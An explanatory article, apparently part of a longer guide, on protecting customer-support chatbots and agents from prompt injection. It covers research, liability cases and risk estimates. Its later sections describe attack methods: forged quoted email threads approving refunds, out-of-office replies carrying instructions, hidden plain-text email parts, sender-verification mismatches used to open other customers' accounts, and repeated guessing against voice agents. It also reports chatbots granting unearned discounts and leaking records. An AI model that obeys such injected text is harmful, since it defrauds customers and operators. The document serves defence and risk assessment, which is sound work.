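# Output integrity in chatbots, customer support and content generation: protecting language-model applications from injected instructions

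## What output integrity is and how injected instructions break it

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next fragment, picks one, appends it and repeats. Companies use these models to build applications such as chatbots that answer customers, support agents that look up orders and start refunds, and tools that condense a few hundred reviews into a paragraph. The operator is the organisation that deploys the model and is responsible for its output.

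A language-model application has output integrity when only people entitled to shape its output can do so, and the model treats everything else it reads as data. Prompt injection, meaning any text that makes a model follow instructions from someone without the authority to give them, breaks that integrity.

### One stream of text

A customer might ask an online kitchenware shop's chatbot whether a certain kettle has a warranty and where last week's order is. Before the model answers, the shop's software gathers material from several places. Some of it comes from retrieval, which means fetching documents relevant to the question and adding them to the model's input.

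| Part of the input | In the shop | Who writes it | Authority over the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions on tone, returns and topics to avoid | The operator | Full |
| Customer's message | The question about the kettle | The customer | May ask for help within the operator's rules |
| Retrieved documents | Product pages, policies, reviews | The operator, sellers, the public | None: material to answer from |
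| Tool results | Order status, a courier's note | Databases and outside firms | None: material to answer from |

The operator knows the information in the last column, but the model's input marks it, at best, with some labels. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) explain that an application usually passes separate messages, each with a role such as "user" or "tool", to a library function that formats them into one string with markers between the parts. The model receives that string as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A well-written library stops a product review from forging a real marker, though the review can still imitate one. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents (models that act through software tools), describes the input as trusted instructions concatenated with untrusted observations, both of which feed the computation of every next token.

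Developers train models to respect the markers. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how well that training holds. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell roles apart using identical web text wrapped in different role markers, so that it could learn only from the markers. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening, where style affected the scores more than the markers did. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct markers, 83% without any markers, and 85% inside markers that labelled them as the user's words. The same measure predicted whether attacks would succeed. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate ranged from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

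Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn the missing boundary into a theorem. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the word "refund" gets the same embedding whoever typed it. Suppose an ideal classifier must guess, from the model's internal representation alone, whether a piece of text came from a trusted or an untrusted source, each being equally likely. Its error rate is

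½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two sources produce identical distributions of representations to 1 when the distributions never overlap. Any overlap leaves some error. For raw embeddings the overlap is obvious, because operators and strangers use the same vocabulary. For the later representations, which mix in context, Pant and colleagues assume overlap instead of deriving it. And a theorem that rules out a perfect guarantee is compatible with a very low failure rate. It also exempts designs that process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders, or that leave decisions about actions to a program outside the model.

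### Three injections in one shop

*Direct injection* comes from the person using the system. For example, a customer tells a shop's assistant to forget the shop's rules and answer only in rhyme, and it does. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) attributes this to the shared input, where a customer's message can contradict the operator's instructions on equal terms. Customers may give the assistant instructions, such as to be brief, but they have no authority to overrule the operator.

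Some definitions of prompt injection exclude attacks by the user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* reserves the term for attacks by a third party who is neither the user nor the AI, and Chen and colleagues also assume an honest user. That makes sense for a personal assistant, where the user is the one to protect. A shop's chatbot needs the wider definition because customers may try to get refunds they are not owed.

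In *indirect injection*, the instruction is in material the system reads. For example, someone reviewing the kettle adds a line telling AI assistants to put a tea towel in the shopper's basket. Days later, another customer asks about the kettle. The system retrieves the review, and the assistant adds the towel without the customer ever seeing the instruction.

*Text-only injection* changes the wording or content of an answer without triggering any action. For example, a seller's product page contains an instruction for assistants to give a kettle's capacity as 2 litres, although the specification on the same page says 1.5. The customer gets a polite, relevant answer with one wrong number. This injection is both text-only and indirect, since "text-only" describes an instruction's effect and "direct" and "indirect" describe the route it takes.

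The nearest published term is "content-only manipulation", from Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) in *The Devil is in the Context*. Their example is a $500 invoice with an injected instruction to report $50 in the summary. Their category is somewhat broader than text-only injection because it also covers altered details of an action the user did ask for, such as the account a payment goes to. They point out that checking which tools the model called, and in what order, cannot establish that the final answer is right.

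Small changes of this sort also appear easier to cause than blatant ones. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a workshop announcement drafted from planning notes. An injected line could tell the model to drop the task and print a slogan, or it could ask for the announcement as planned but with the start moved from 10 a.m. to 11 a.m. They tested seven models on language tasks from ten datasets, allowing three attack runs per task. In every model, attacks aimed at a plausible but incorrect answer succeeded on a larger share of tasks than a baseline of fixed, unrelated targets, by 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points. An operator who sees a few crude commands fail on the chatbot therefore has little evidence that it would resist subtler changes, such as a wrong capacity or starting time.

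### Secrets, mistakes and lies

Computer security has long distinguished integrity from confidentiality. *SPA* (2026), a paper on controlling information flow in agents, describes a classical model of each. The Bell–LaPadula model protects confidentiality by keeping sensitive data from those not authorised to receive it, and the Biba model protects integrity by keeping untrustworthy data from influencing actions that require trustworthy inputs. A shop assistant that reveals another customer's address fails on confidentiality. One that quotes a 90-day return window because a review contained an instruction to do so fails on integrity, even though it reveals no confidential data. Attackers can use injection to cause either failure, and a defence that catches data leaks may not prevent the second.

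The assistant may also get the return window wrong without an attacker. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) distinguishes failures of epistemic integrity (whether a system represents evidence and uncertainty faithfully) from failures of control integrity (whether authority and permissions hold up under attack). Both misinform the customer, but they differ for the operator because attackers choose which error occurs and can keep producing it wherever it is useful to them.

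A planted falsehood is harder to classify. It is a false statement, with no instruction in it, put where the model will read it as fact. In December 2025 the security firm Aurascape reported that scammers had planted fake airline support numbers on compromised government and university websites, and that AI assistants then recommended those numbers as official. The firm has an interest in alarming people, but the technique is plausible without unusual assumptions. The assistants treated the false numbers as data and followed no injected instruction, so output integrity in the strict sense was preserved, even though a traveller who called one of the numbers would reach a scammer.

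Tools that look for injected instructions miss nearly all such statements. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, planted plain false sentences in an AI agent's stored memory, such as a wrong count of the user's playlists. These sentences made up 1.2% of the stored text, and accuracy on a standard memory test fell from 0.850 to 0.300. The agent's screening system, which caught 83% of indirect injections in a separate test, refused none of the 360 false entries. A screener would have to know the right answer to spot a wrong one. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) gives the same explanation for why its own detector misses planted facts. The detector caught 14.3% of them before further training to detect injected instructions, and 0.7% afterward.

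### An ideal, and what it leaves out

Chen and colleagues supply a compact statement of what perfect resistance would mean. Write *x*_clean for an input without an injection, *x*_inj for the same input with one added, and π(· | *x*) for the probabilities a model gives to all its possible outputs on input *x*. The ideal model satisfies

π(· | *x*_inj) = π(· | *x*_clean)

The model should give the kettle's capacity as 1.5 litres exactly as often with the seller's line on the page as without it. The equation compares distributions because models choose words partly at random, so two runs on the same input can differ, and a tester can conclude little from a single good answer. A model that always returned a blank page would also satisfy the equation, so Chen and colleagues also require the ideal model to behave on clean inputs just as the undefended one did.

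The idea comes from noninterference, an older security property that holds when changes to a protected input cannot affect what an observer sees. The idea is hard to apply to a shop because the phrase "with the injection removed" requires somebody to decide what the injection is.

A review that reports a leaking kettle comes from a stranger and ought to change the summary. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, deal with this by limiting what the output must ignore. Let *q* be the user's request, *d* the untrusted data, *J* the system's judgement and δ an insertion into the data. They require

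*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ δ) = *J*(*q*, *d*)

only where δ is irrelevant to the task, meaning that it would not alter the answer a correct reasoner reaches. Self-praise inserted into a scientific paper should leave a reviewing agent's score where it was, while a real flaw should lower it. This handles the leaking kettle. It also moves the difficulty into the phrase "correct reasoner". The capacity of a kettle has one right answer. Three hundred mixed reviews have many fair summaries, and the formula gives no help in choosing among them.

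In other tasks, the model must keep the suspicious sentence. If the shop translates reviews for foreign customers, the translation should include the line about the tea towel as part of the reviewer's text. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, built 1,168 test cases in which obeying an inserted sentence, processing it as text and dropping it each produce a different output. None of 48 combinations of model, setting and defence did well at avoiding both obeying the sentence and dropping it. The most secure combination obeyed it in under 1% of cases but dropped it in more than a quarter. The model that dropped it least, in 3.5% of cases, obeyed it in about half. Whether a sentence counts as an injection can also depend on the request. Chang and colleagues observe that "Send the completed report to the address below" is content when the user wants a summary,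 but a legitimate command when the user has asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions.

The equation does not cover planted falsehoods, because they are part of *x*_clean from the start. *ToxicRAG* (2026), a study of poisoned document collections, accordingly treats them as related to prompt injection but distinct from it. The equation also fits direct injection badly, because Chen and colleagues assume that the system knows which parts of its input to trust, and a customer's message can contain a proper question and an attempted override in the same sentence.

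Even so, an operator can compare a system against the ideal once someone has identified which uses justify the effort. A use is security-sensitive when someone relies on the output and someone else gains by changing it. For example, shoppers rely on a review summary, and sellers gain if it is more favorable. A shop relies on its assistant to apply the refund rules, and some customers gain if it grants refunds the rules don't allow. A birthday rhyme written for a customer is not security-sensitive, because nobody relies on it and nobody gains by changing it.

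### The "inherently confusable" deputy

In recruitment, a company may rely on a model to score CVs, and a candidate can gain by hiding a line in their CV that tells the model to approve it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 8 December 2025, uses this example to argue that prompt injection may never go away. David C wrote it as the centre's technical director for platforms research.

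David C was criticising an analogy, popular among security professionals, between prompt injection and SQL injection. In SQL injection, a website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, and the visitor types part of a command. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never executes the text. Language models have no equivalent separation. According to David C, a model only predicts the next token, without distinguishing data from instructions, and every attempt to train or prompt it to make that distinction imposes a concept that the underlying technology lacks.

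He prefers to call the model a confused deputy, the security term for a program with privileges that someone without them tricks into misusing those privileges. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy. A model, he argues, is "inherently confusable", so the operator should work on the likelihood and the impact of an attack:

- put fixed, non-AI limits on what the system can do;
- when a model processes text from some party, cut its privileges to that party's level;
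- mark external text as data, which makes attacks harder, but do not count on lists of banned phrases, since an attacker can always reword;
- log inputs, outputs and tool calls, because attackers usually need several tries.

If the operator cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may be a poor use of a language model. David C fears a repeat of the 2010s, when companies built SQL databases into their websites before most had dealt with SQL injection. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims.

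### Replies from training and from design

A model with no built-in distinction between instructions and data may still be able to learn a dependable one, as it learns grammar. Chen and colleagues tried to train a model to do this. Attackers who had 800 attempts per task succeeded against it on 8.8% of tasks in one agent benchmark, compared with 81.3% for the undefended model. In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist manipulation better than a human agent would, but says such a model may be impractical or too expensive for a given application. Neither source claims that attacks can be eliminated, and Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that the problem, much like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

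OpenAI draws a comparison with a human support worker who can issue refunds and gift cards. The employer expects customers to deceive that worker occasionally, so it caps the refunds. This is very close to the NCSC's advice. OpenAI and the NCSC differ mostly on how small the remaining risk can get.

Advocates of system design go further because they can prove security guarantees. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a programming language for agents in which every value carries a label recording where it came from, and gives a machine-checked proof of noninterference for the program that runs the model. Such guarantees hold even if the model follows injected instructions.

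They leave out much of what a shop needs, though. Qu and colleagues reviewed the leading designs and found that the guarantees cover which tools an agent calls and with what data, but don't protect the agent's judgement. A paper that contains praise for itself can still get a glowing review from an agent that never makes an unauthorised call. In the shop, a hard limit can stop the assistant from refunding £500, but it can't stop a review summary from being more favourable than the reviews, because the assistant has to read the reviews to write it.

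## Deciding which outputs need protection

An operator that cannot guarantee every answer has to choose which answers to protect most. It helps to list the kinds of output the system produces and ask, for each one, who gains by changing it, who bears the loss and whether anyone can undo it. The kitchenware shop's list might look like this.

| Output | Example | Who gains by changing it | Who bears the loss | Can anyone undo it? |
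|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of fact | A kettle's capacity | A seller | The customer who relied on it | Usually, with a return |
| Commitment | A price, voucher or refund | The customer | The shop | Until the shop pays or ships |
| Link or contact detail | A payment page, a helpline number | A scammer | The customer | Rarely, once money has gone |
| Account action | A new delivery address or login email | A thief | The account holder | Sometimes, with effort |
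| Internal record | A note in the customer's file | The customer, a courier | The shop | Only if someone notices |
| Published text | A summary of reviews | A seller | Everyone who buys on the strength of it | The text, but not the purchases |

One reply can contain several of these, and each needs a different check. For example, a shop's assistant might give a kettle's capacity, offer free return postage and link to a form.

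Internal records need protection too, though they are easy to overlook because customers don't see them. If the assistant writes a note in the customer's file after each chat, a customer could get it to record falsely that a manager has approved a refund, and an employee who reads the note a week later may pay it. Account actions can do damage well beyond one order, as in the thefts of Instagram accounts through an AI support agent.

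People may manipulate a chatbot for reasons other than money. In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp got the chatbot of the parcel company DPD to swear, criticize DPD's service and write a rude haiku about the company, as SecurityWeek's *Beware* recounts. DPD blamed an error after an update and shut the chatbot down, while others thought Beauchamp had persuaded it to ignore its rules. The haiku didn't commit DPD to anything, but the incident embarrassed the company and left it without its chatbot for a time. A list of protected outputs limited to prices and refunds would have missed that risk.

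### A ranking with numbers

A rough sum helps to put the list in order:

expected loss per month = attempts per month × success rate × loss per success

In this invented example, customers try to talk the shop's assistant into giving them vouchers they are not owed, and scammers try to make it give out a false payment link.

| Output | Attempts per month | Success rate | Successes per month | Loss per success | Expected loss per month |
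|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unearned voucher | 200 | 5% | 10 | £40 | £400 |
| False payment link | 20 | 1% | 0.2 | £3,000 | £600 |

The payment link ranks above the vouchers, although the shop would see ten voucher frauds a month and, on average, only one false link every five months. A team that ranked outputs by number of incidents would fix the vouchers first.

However, the ranking reverses if the link attack works less than about 0.67% of the time, and rates that small are hard to measure. If 20 test attacks all fail, the true rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level, which would mean more than £8,000 a month. The shop would need about 300 failed attacks in a row to lower that limit to 1%.

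Published rates may not fit the formula either. According to SecurityWeek, 17% of participants in a public contest run by the security firm Immersive Labs in 2023 got a secret out of the best-protected version of a chatbot built on GPT-3.5. The formula uses the success rate per attempt, but this figure is the success rate per person. GPT-3.5 is also long out of date.

An average doesn't show how unevenly losses arrive. On the figures above, the shop has an 82% chance of no false link in any given month, but a 91% chance of at least one in a year. It can probably survive a £3,000 loss. But if the scammer planted the link in a help article that the assistant retrieves for every question about payment, one success could reach hundreds of customers before anyone noticed. The worst credible case is a better guide than the average for outputs that can reach so many customers at once.

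The expected loss also depends on whose losses the shop counts. The £3,000 might come from twenty customers who each pay £150 to a scammer. If the shop counts only its own costs, say £200 of staff time per incident, the expected loss from false links falls from £600 to £40 a month, far below that from vouchers, even though customers lose just as much. The shop should count customers' losses in full, even if it records them separately.

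If a customer posts a successful voucher trick online, attempts can rise from 200 a month to 2,000, which raises the estimate from £400 to £4,000 even if the success rate stays the same. The shop should redo the estimate when that happens, and whenever it lets the assistant do something new.

### Who answers for what the chatbot says

The law partly determines how much of a loss the operator bears. In December 2023, Chris Bakke told the chatbot on the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, to agree with whatever he said and to call every reply legally binding. He then offered one dollar for a new Tahoe, a large SUV, and the chatbot accepted. The dealership took the chatbot down, and Bakke did not get the car.

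In the best-known chatbot case to reach a ruling, the chatbot gave a wrong answer without anyone manipulating it. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's bereavement page, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied within a week, and spent months writing to the airline for a partial refund, which it refused.

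The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision in British Columbia, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that:

- the airline owed a duty of care;
- its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading;
- it made the statement negligently;
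- Moffatt reasonably relied on it;
- the reliance caused a loss.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

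The decision is famous but not especially weighty. Hedley's (2024) email to a list of legal academics, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it low-level and its analysis rather superficial. Air Canada also defended itself poorly, giving no information about how the chatbot worked. It relied on contract terms without producing them, so Rivers never had to decide whether clear terms would have protected the airline.

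News reports often get the legal basis slightly wrong. For example, The Star's *You can now get discounts by haggling with AI chatbots* (2024) describes an airline forced to honour a discount. The damages did roughly equal the discount, but Rivers awarded them for a careless misstatement, not to enforce a promise. The distinction matters to anyone trying to hold a dealer to a chatbot's offer of a Tahoe for one dollar.

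### Promises extracted by manipulation

In common-law countries, one of the two main ways a customer can hold a business to its chatbot's words is a claim for misrepresentation, like Moffatt's. The customer must show that they reasonably relied on what the chatbot said. Someone who told the chatbot what to say knows where the words came from, and can hardly claim to have relied on them as information from the business.

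A contract claim has a similar problem. The customer would have to argue that the chatbot had apparent authority, meaning that the business's own conduct gave the customer good reason to think the chatbot could make binding commitments for it. A customer who gets a one-dollar price by telling the chatbot to agree has no such reason. Courts are also reluctant to enforce an offer that the other party knew was a mistake. Either claim is much stronger if the customer sees a plausible discount in the official chat window and did nothing to produce it.

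Customers who haggle with a chatbot fall somewhere in between. In February 2026 a British business owner wrote on Reddit that a customer had talked the website's chatbot up from a 25% discount to 80% and ordered goods worth more than £8,000. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article on Syracuse University's website, adds that the shop's system rejected the chatbot's discount code, so the customer paid a deposit and typed the code into the order's comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. According to dev.ua, the customer threatened to sue.

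The story comes from one anonymous post, but it tests the argument well. The rejected code would count against the customer, because it was a clear sign that the shop had not agreed. But asking for a better price is normal, and it is hard to say when persistence becomes manipulation. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* concludes that a business should stand behind what its chatbot says. That seems right for a believable discount, but much too generous to the customer when a chatbot agrees to sell a car for one dollar.

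A shop that deploys a chatbot to haggle would have a harder time denying the chatbot's authority. The Star reports that the co-founder of Nibble, one such chatbot, claimed in 2024 that none of the social media users who tried to trick it had succeeded.

Publicity can make a chatbot's error cost its operator more than the law requires. In 2026 BMW Toronto's chatbot, Quinn, offered a customer named Giacomelli C$27,162.79 for a used BMW X3. According to The Autopian, a sales consultant called moments later to withdraw the offer. Giacomelli had not manipulated the chatbot. It had mistaken the amount he owed on the car for the amount the dealership would pay, which the sales manager attributed to an employee's miscommunication. The Drive reports that the dealership reinstated the offer after CBC News contacted it. The dealership paid even though Giacomelli would have struggled to show a loss from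 relying on an offer that lasted only moments.

An operator can defend itself by pointing to the customer's manipulation only when the injection is direct. In indirect injection, one person manipulates the system and another relies on its answer. If a seller's hidden instruction makes the system overstate the kettle's capacity, a customer who buys the kettle for that reason has relied on the answer as honestly as Moffatt did. The shop could reply that it took reasonable care. *Moffatt* does not settle how much care against injection is reasonable, though test results and security certificates might help the shop show that it took enough.

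### Rulings and rules since 2025

A German court has since gone further than Rivers. The chatbot of Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments, falsely told people that the company's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. According to the judgment, published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the company's website had never made this claim. The website had advertised that some of the company's current or former doctors held specialist titles, so the chatbot may have confused them with the directors.

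On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled that the answers given by Aesthetify's chatbot counted as the company's own conduct, as the law firm Härting explains. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the company would have been responsible even if it had given the chatbot only correct data. MME (2026) reports that although the company had shut the chatbot down, the court ordered it to stop because it had not given a formal undertaking to do so.

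The consumer association sued under unfair competition law, and the case did not depend on any patient's loss. Unlike in Moffatt's claim, then, an operator could face an injunction over a false statement before anyone has lost money. The court's reasoning might also apply to false statements caused by an injection, since a company is not excused because its own data was correct. But the case involved no attacker, and the judgment was not final. The court gave permission to appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice because the questions were new. DLA Piper (2026) reads this and another case as early signs that judges will treat chatbot statements like any other text on a website.

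China's Hangzhou Internet Court sided with the developer in January 2026, on quite different facts. A user asked an AI app about a university. The app invented a campus, insisted that it existed and promised 100,000 yuan if this was wrong. The user sued the developer for 9,999 yuan, City News Service reports. According to Sixth Tone, the court held that an AI system cannot make a legally binding promise by itself and that the developer had not authorised it to make one on the company's behalf. Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations* adds that users in such cases must prove both fault by the developer and concrete harm.

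Neither side appealed, notes Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG, who finds that Chinese courts have so far favoured providers with conspicuous warnings and reasonable technical safeguards. A shop should be slow to take comfort from this, because the app was answering a question about a university unconnected to its provider and had not been set up to offer compensation. A shop's assistant that quotes the shop's own prices and return policy is much closer to the German chatbot that described its own company's directors.

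California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as narrow. Under the text in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a claimant still has to prove the rest of the case, and a defendant can still bring evidence about causation and foreseeability. A dealership sued over a one-dollar car could therefore argue that the customer caused the harm, but not that its chatbot did so autonomously. An operator would struggle to argue that indirect injection was unforeseeable, because the attack is so well publicised.

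New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed rules on automated customer service on 20 October 2026. The rules would apply to any company doing business in the city and carry fines of $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each later one, according to Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*. The department scheduled a public hearing for 19 November.

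Companies would have to disclose that a customer is dealing with a machine. Brinsa (2026), in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, describes several other provisions:

- Repeatedly and unreasonably giving customers irrelevant or wrong information would count as a deceptive practice.
- The city would presume a violation if the system offered no way to reach a person, though the business could rebut that.
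- Violators would owe restitution to the customers they harmed.
- Reliance on a technology would be no defence to a violation of any law or rule the department enforces.

The city wrote these rules to address bad service, and a single injected falsehood might not break them. Restitution could still change the shop's ranking. If the shop had to repay customers who lost money through false payment links, it would bear much of the £600 a month itself and could no longer treat those links as costing it only £40.

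Human support will also become harder to avoid. From 1 January 2027, California businesses must try to connect customers stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). A company that hopes to pay for its chatbot by closing its call centre needs to allow for the staff this requires.

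### When a use should not go ahead

An operator can decide whether a model should produce a given output at all by assuming that an attack has succeeded and working out the consequences. A shop can probably tolerate a rude poem or a £40 voucher. If the consequences are worse, the operator should look for a limit that holds whatever the model writes. For instance, ordinary code can insert the payment link from a fixed list, so that the assistant never has to write one.

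Sometimes no such limit exists. If a customer asks whether a pressure cooker with a cracked seal is safe to use, a wrong answer could lead to someone being scalded, and no cap on refunds would help. The shop would also gain very little from answering, so it should show the manufacturer's safety instructions word for word, without using the model. The NCSC's advice that some tasks are a poor use of a language model applies here.

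In less serious cases, the shop can decide by comparing savings with expected losses. If letting the assistant write payment links saves £150 of staff time a month but costs customers an expected £600, the shop should stop allowing it, even if most of the £600 never appears in its accounts.

Operators can easily overestimate the savings. Brinsa notes that companies often judge a support chatbot by how many conversations never reach an employee, which counts a conversation as a success even if the customer gave up. The benefit also varies by task. Brinsa reports that the New York proposal cites a 2023 Gartner survey in which customers who used a chatbot resolved 58% of returns and cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes. Those figures predate today's models, so an operator should collect its own. An operator whose chatbot settles few billing disputes loses little by no longer letting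 it handle them.

A simpler tool may be enough. In *A Word of Caution*, the law firm McMillan suggests that companies consider whether a rule-based chatbot, which follows a fixed script, would be safer. The firm also recommends notices about possible errors but warns that these may not fully protect the company. Warnings have helped providers in China, but they will not recover money that a customer loses to a scammer.

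The operator will usually withdraw one kind of output and keep the rest of the chatbot, and somebody then has to take over the withdrawn work. Brinsa describes a customer who gets past the chatbot but reaches a representative with no power to reverse a charge. A shop that takes refund disputes away from its assistant needs to give them to an employee who can issue a refund.

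## Tracing hostile text in chatbots and customer support

Once the kitchenware shop knows which outputs to protect, it has to find out whose words can reach the model that produces them. The customer in the chat window is the obvious source, but the model may also read emails and the older messages quoted beneath them, attachments, phone call transcripts, past tickets, help pages, forum comments and the descriptions people add to payments.

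For each channel, the shop should work out who can write to it, whose authority the agent might wrongly attribute to the text, and how a failure would show up in logs or complaints. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), a paper on indirect injection, calls this misattribution an authority mismatch. In customer support, that authority often belongs to a particular person or document, so the agent may mistake a stranger's words for those of an account holder, a manager or the company's refund policy.

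Much of the evidence on these channels comes from Inti De Ceukelaire, who presented his attacks on AI support agents at the DEF CON 34 hacker conference. He is a founding member of Intigriti, a platform for bug bounties (rewards that companies pay to outsiders who report security flaws). Ayoub and De Ceukelaire (2026), in *Hacking AI customer service agents*, report that the work earned over $50,000 in bounties in a few weekends. Companies evidently took some of the flaws seriously, but the article doesn't break down the total by technique, so it doesn't show how common each flaw is. Intigriti also has a financial interest in the subject, because its income comes from companies that pay for such reports.

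### Chat and email

Normally only the customer can write in the chat window, and the agent should follow ordinary requests such as "track my order". Problems arise when the agent accepts a customer's false claim to have more authority. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, gives an example from the security firm Barracuda in which someone pretends to put a support bot into maintenance mode so that it will reveal its configuration. The log of such an attack often shows one customer rewording a request until the agent complies. Complaints are a poor way to detect these attacks, because a customer who has won an undeserved voucher has no reason to complain.

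Hostile text may also harm other customers. Mitchell (2025), in *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, describes how the security firm Zenity copied a customer-service agent that McKinsey had built with Microsoft's tools, connected the copy to a test database, and got it to output complete customer records. Microsoft has since blocked the injection that Zenity used.

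Many chatbots will email a transcript of the conversation on request. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire show that an attacker can use this feature to send someone else a phishing message (one that tricks people into giving away passwords or money) from the company's real support address. The company would probably first hear of the attack from a recipient who had never used its chat.

Anyone can write to a support address, so the agent has to establish who sent an email before it opens an account. A receiving mail server can check whether the message came from a server that the owner of the sender's domain has approved. In one attack that Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe, the email passed this check because the check used the attacker's own address, but the account lookup used a customer's address from the same email. The agent then opened that customer's account and sent the details to the attacker.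 The customer might never notice, but the mismatch between the verified address and the account would appear in the logs.

An email containing a hostile instruction can come from the customer's real mailbox, so checking the sender won't catch it. An attacker can pose as the shop's support team and write to a customer who has an out-of-office reply switched on. The customer's mail server then automatically replies to the shop and repeats the attacker's subject line, which contains the instruction. Automatic replies usually carry a label in their headers, so the shop's software can set them aside before the agent reads them.

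Quoted replies are easy to forge because the sender can edit everything in an email, including the older messages quoted below it. In one example from Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, the attacker typed a fake earlier exchange in which the support team approved a $4,200 refund. The software that displays emails to staff turned the quoted lines into a separate message from the support team, and the agent accepted it as an internal approval.

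Fraudsters already use forged threads against people on a large scale. Smalley (2026), in *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails*, reports on an August 2026 campaign of more than a million emails asking accounts departments to pay nearly $50,000. The emails included an invented exchange between the company's chief executive and a supplier. A shop can protect both its staff and its agent by checking its own sent mail for the approval.

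A human reviewer may also see a different message from the one the agent reads. An email can contain formatted and plain-text versions that don't match. The reviewer might see a routine password reset request in the formatted version while the agent reads an instruction in the plain text. Attackers can also use invisible text, or an image that their server swaps depending on who requests it. If the shop relies on an employee to approve refunds, that employee needs to see exactly what the model received.

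The person who sends a hostile attachment may be innocent. A customer who forwards a supplier's invoice may not know that it contains hidden text. The agent should give the invoice no more authority than it would give the supplier.

Criminals have begun to hide injections in real emails, but it is hard to tell how often. Barracuda analysed phishing emails whose hidden text could make an AI assistant present them as urgent. The sender's and recipient's addresses were identical, so the messages looked like internal mail. According to Mascellino, Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. In June 2026, Scholten and Filar wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the injections they had seen in use were meant to get malicious emails past AI security tools. That October, their firm reported an invoice fraud aimed at email agents.

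Anyone comparing such reports should check the definitions. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* calls an attack "direct" if it targets an agent and "indirect" if it targets a security filter, although both arrive by email.

Hidden characters in a log don't prove an injection either. Microsoft (2026) searched emails for invisible characters that can conceal instructions to a model, but instead found finance-themed phishing that used the characters to evade filters. An early version of the search also flagged the emojis for the English, Scottish and Welsh flags, which contain the same characters.

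### Phone calls

A voice agent usually uses the same kind of language model as a chatbot, with speech recognition in front of it, as Zhang explains in *For Prompt Injection, Press 1*, a DEF CON 34 poster. A caller can therefore try the same persuasion as a customer in the chat window.

Phone support also brings weak identity checks. Some systems trust the caller's number, which callers can fake. Others ask for something guessable. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe an account takeover that required only repeated guesses at the last four digits of a Social Security number. A shop that limits guesses in chat may still allow an attacker a new set of guesses with every phone call.

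Li, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Aegis*, had an AI caller attack voice agents in a simulated bank, IT help desk and logistics firm. They built the agents on seven models and compared two ways of connecting them to customer records:

| Attack | Agent reads records directly | Agent can only send queries |
|---|---|---|
| Getting past the identity check | 9–18% | 0% |
| Planting false instructions in the conversation history or records | 4–19% | 7–15% |

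The ranges cover the seven models. A separate program can check the caller's answer to a security question, so that the agent never sees the correct answer and cannot reveal it. This does not protect against false instructions in the history, which succeeded slightly more often against five of the models.

The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the comparison between the two designs is more useful than the rates. Human callers got past the identity check more often than the AI caller did, which suggests automated tests can understate this risk.

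The shop should keep recordings as well as transcripts, at least for disputed calls. Speech recognition can get an order number wrong, and the transcript alone might then make an honest caller look like someone guessing other people's order numbers.

### Text already in the company's systems

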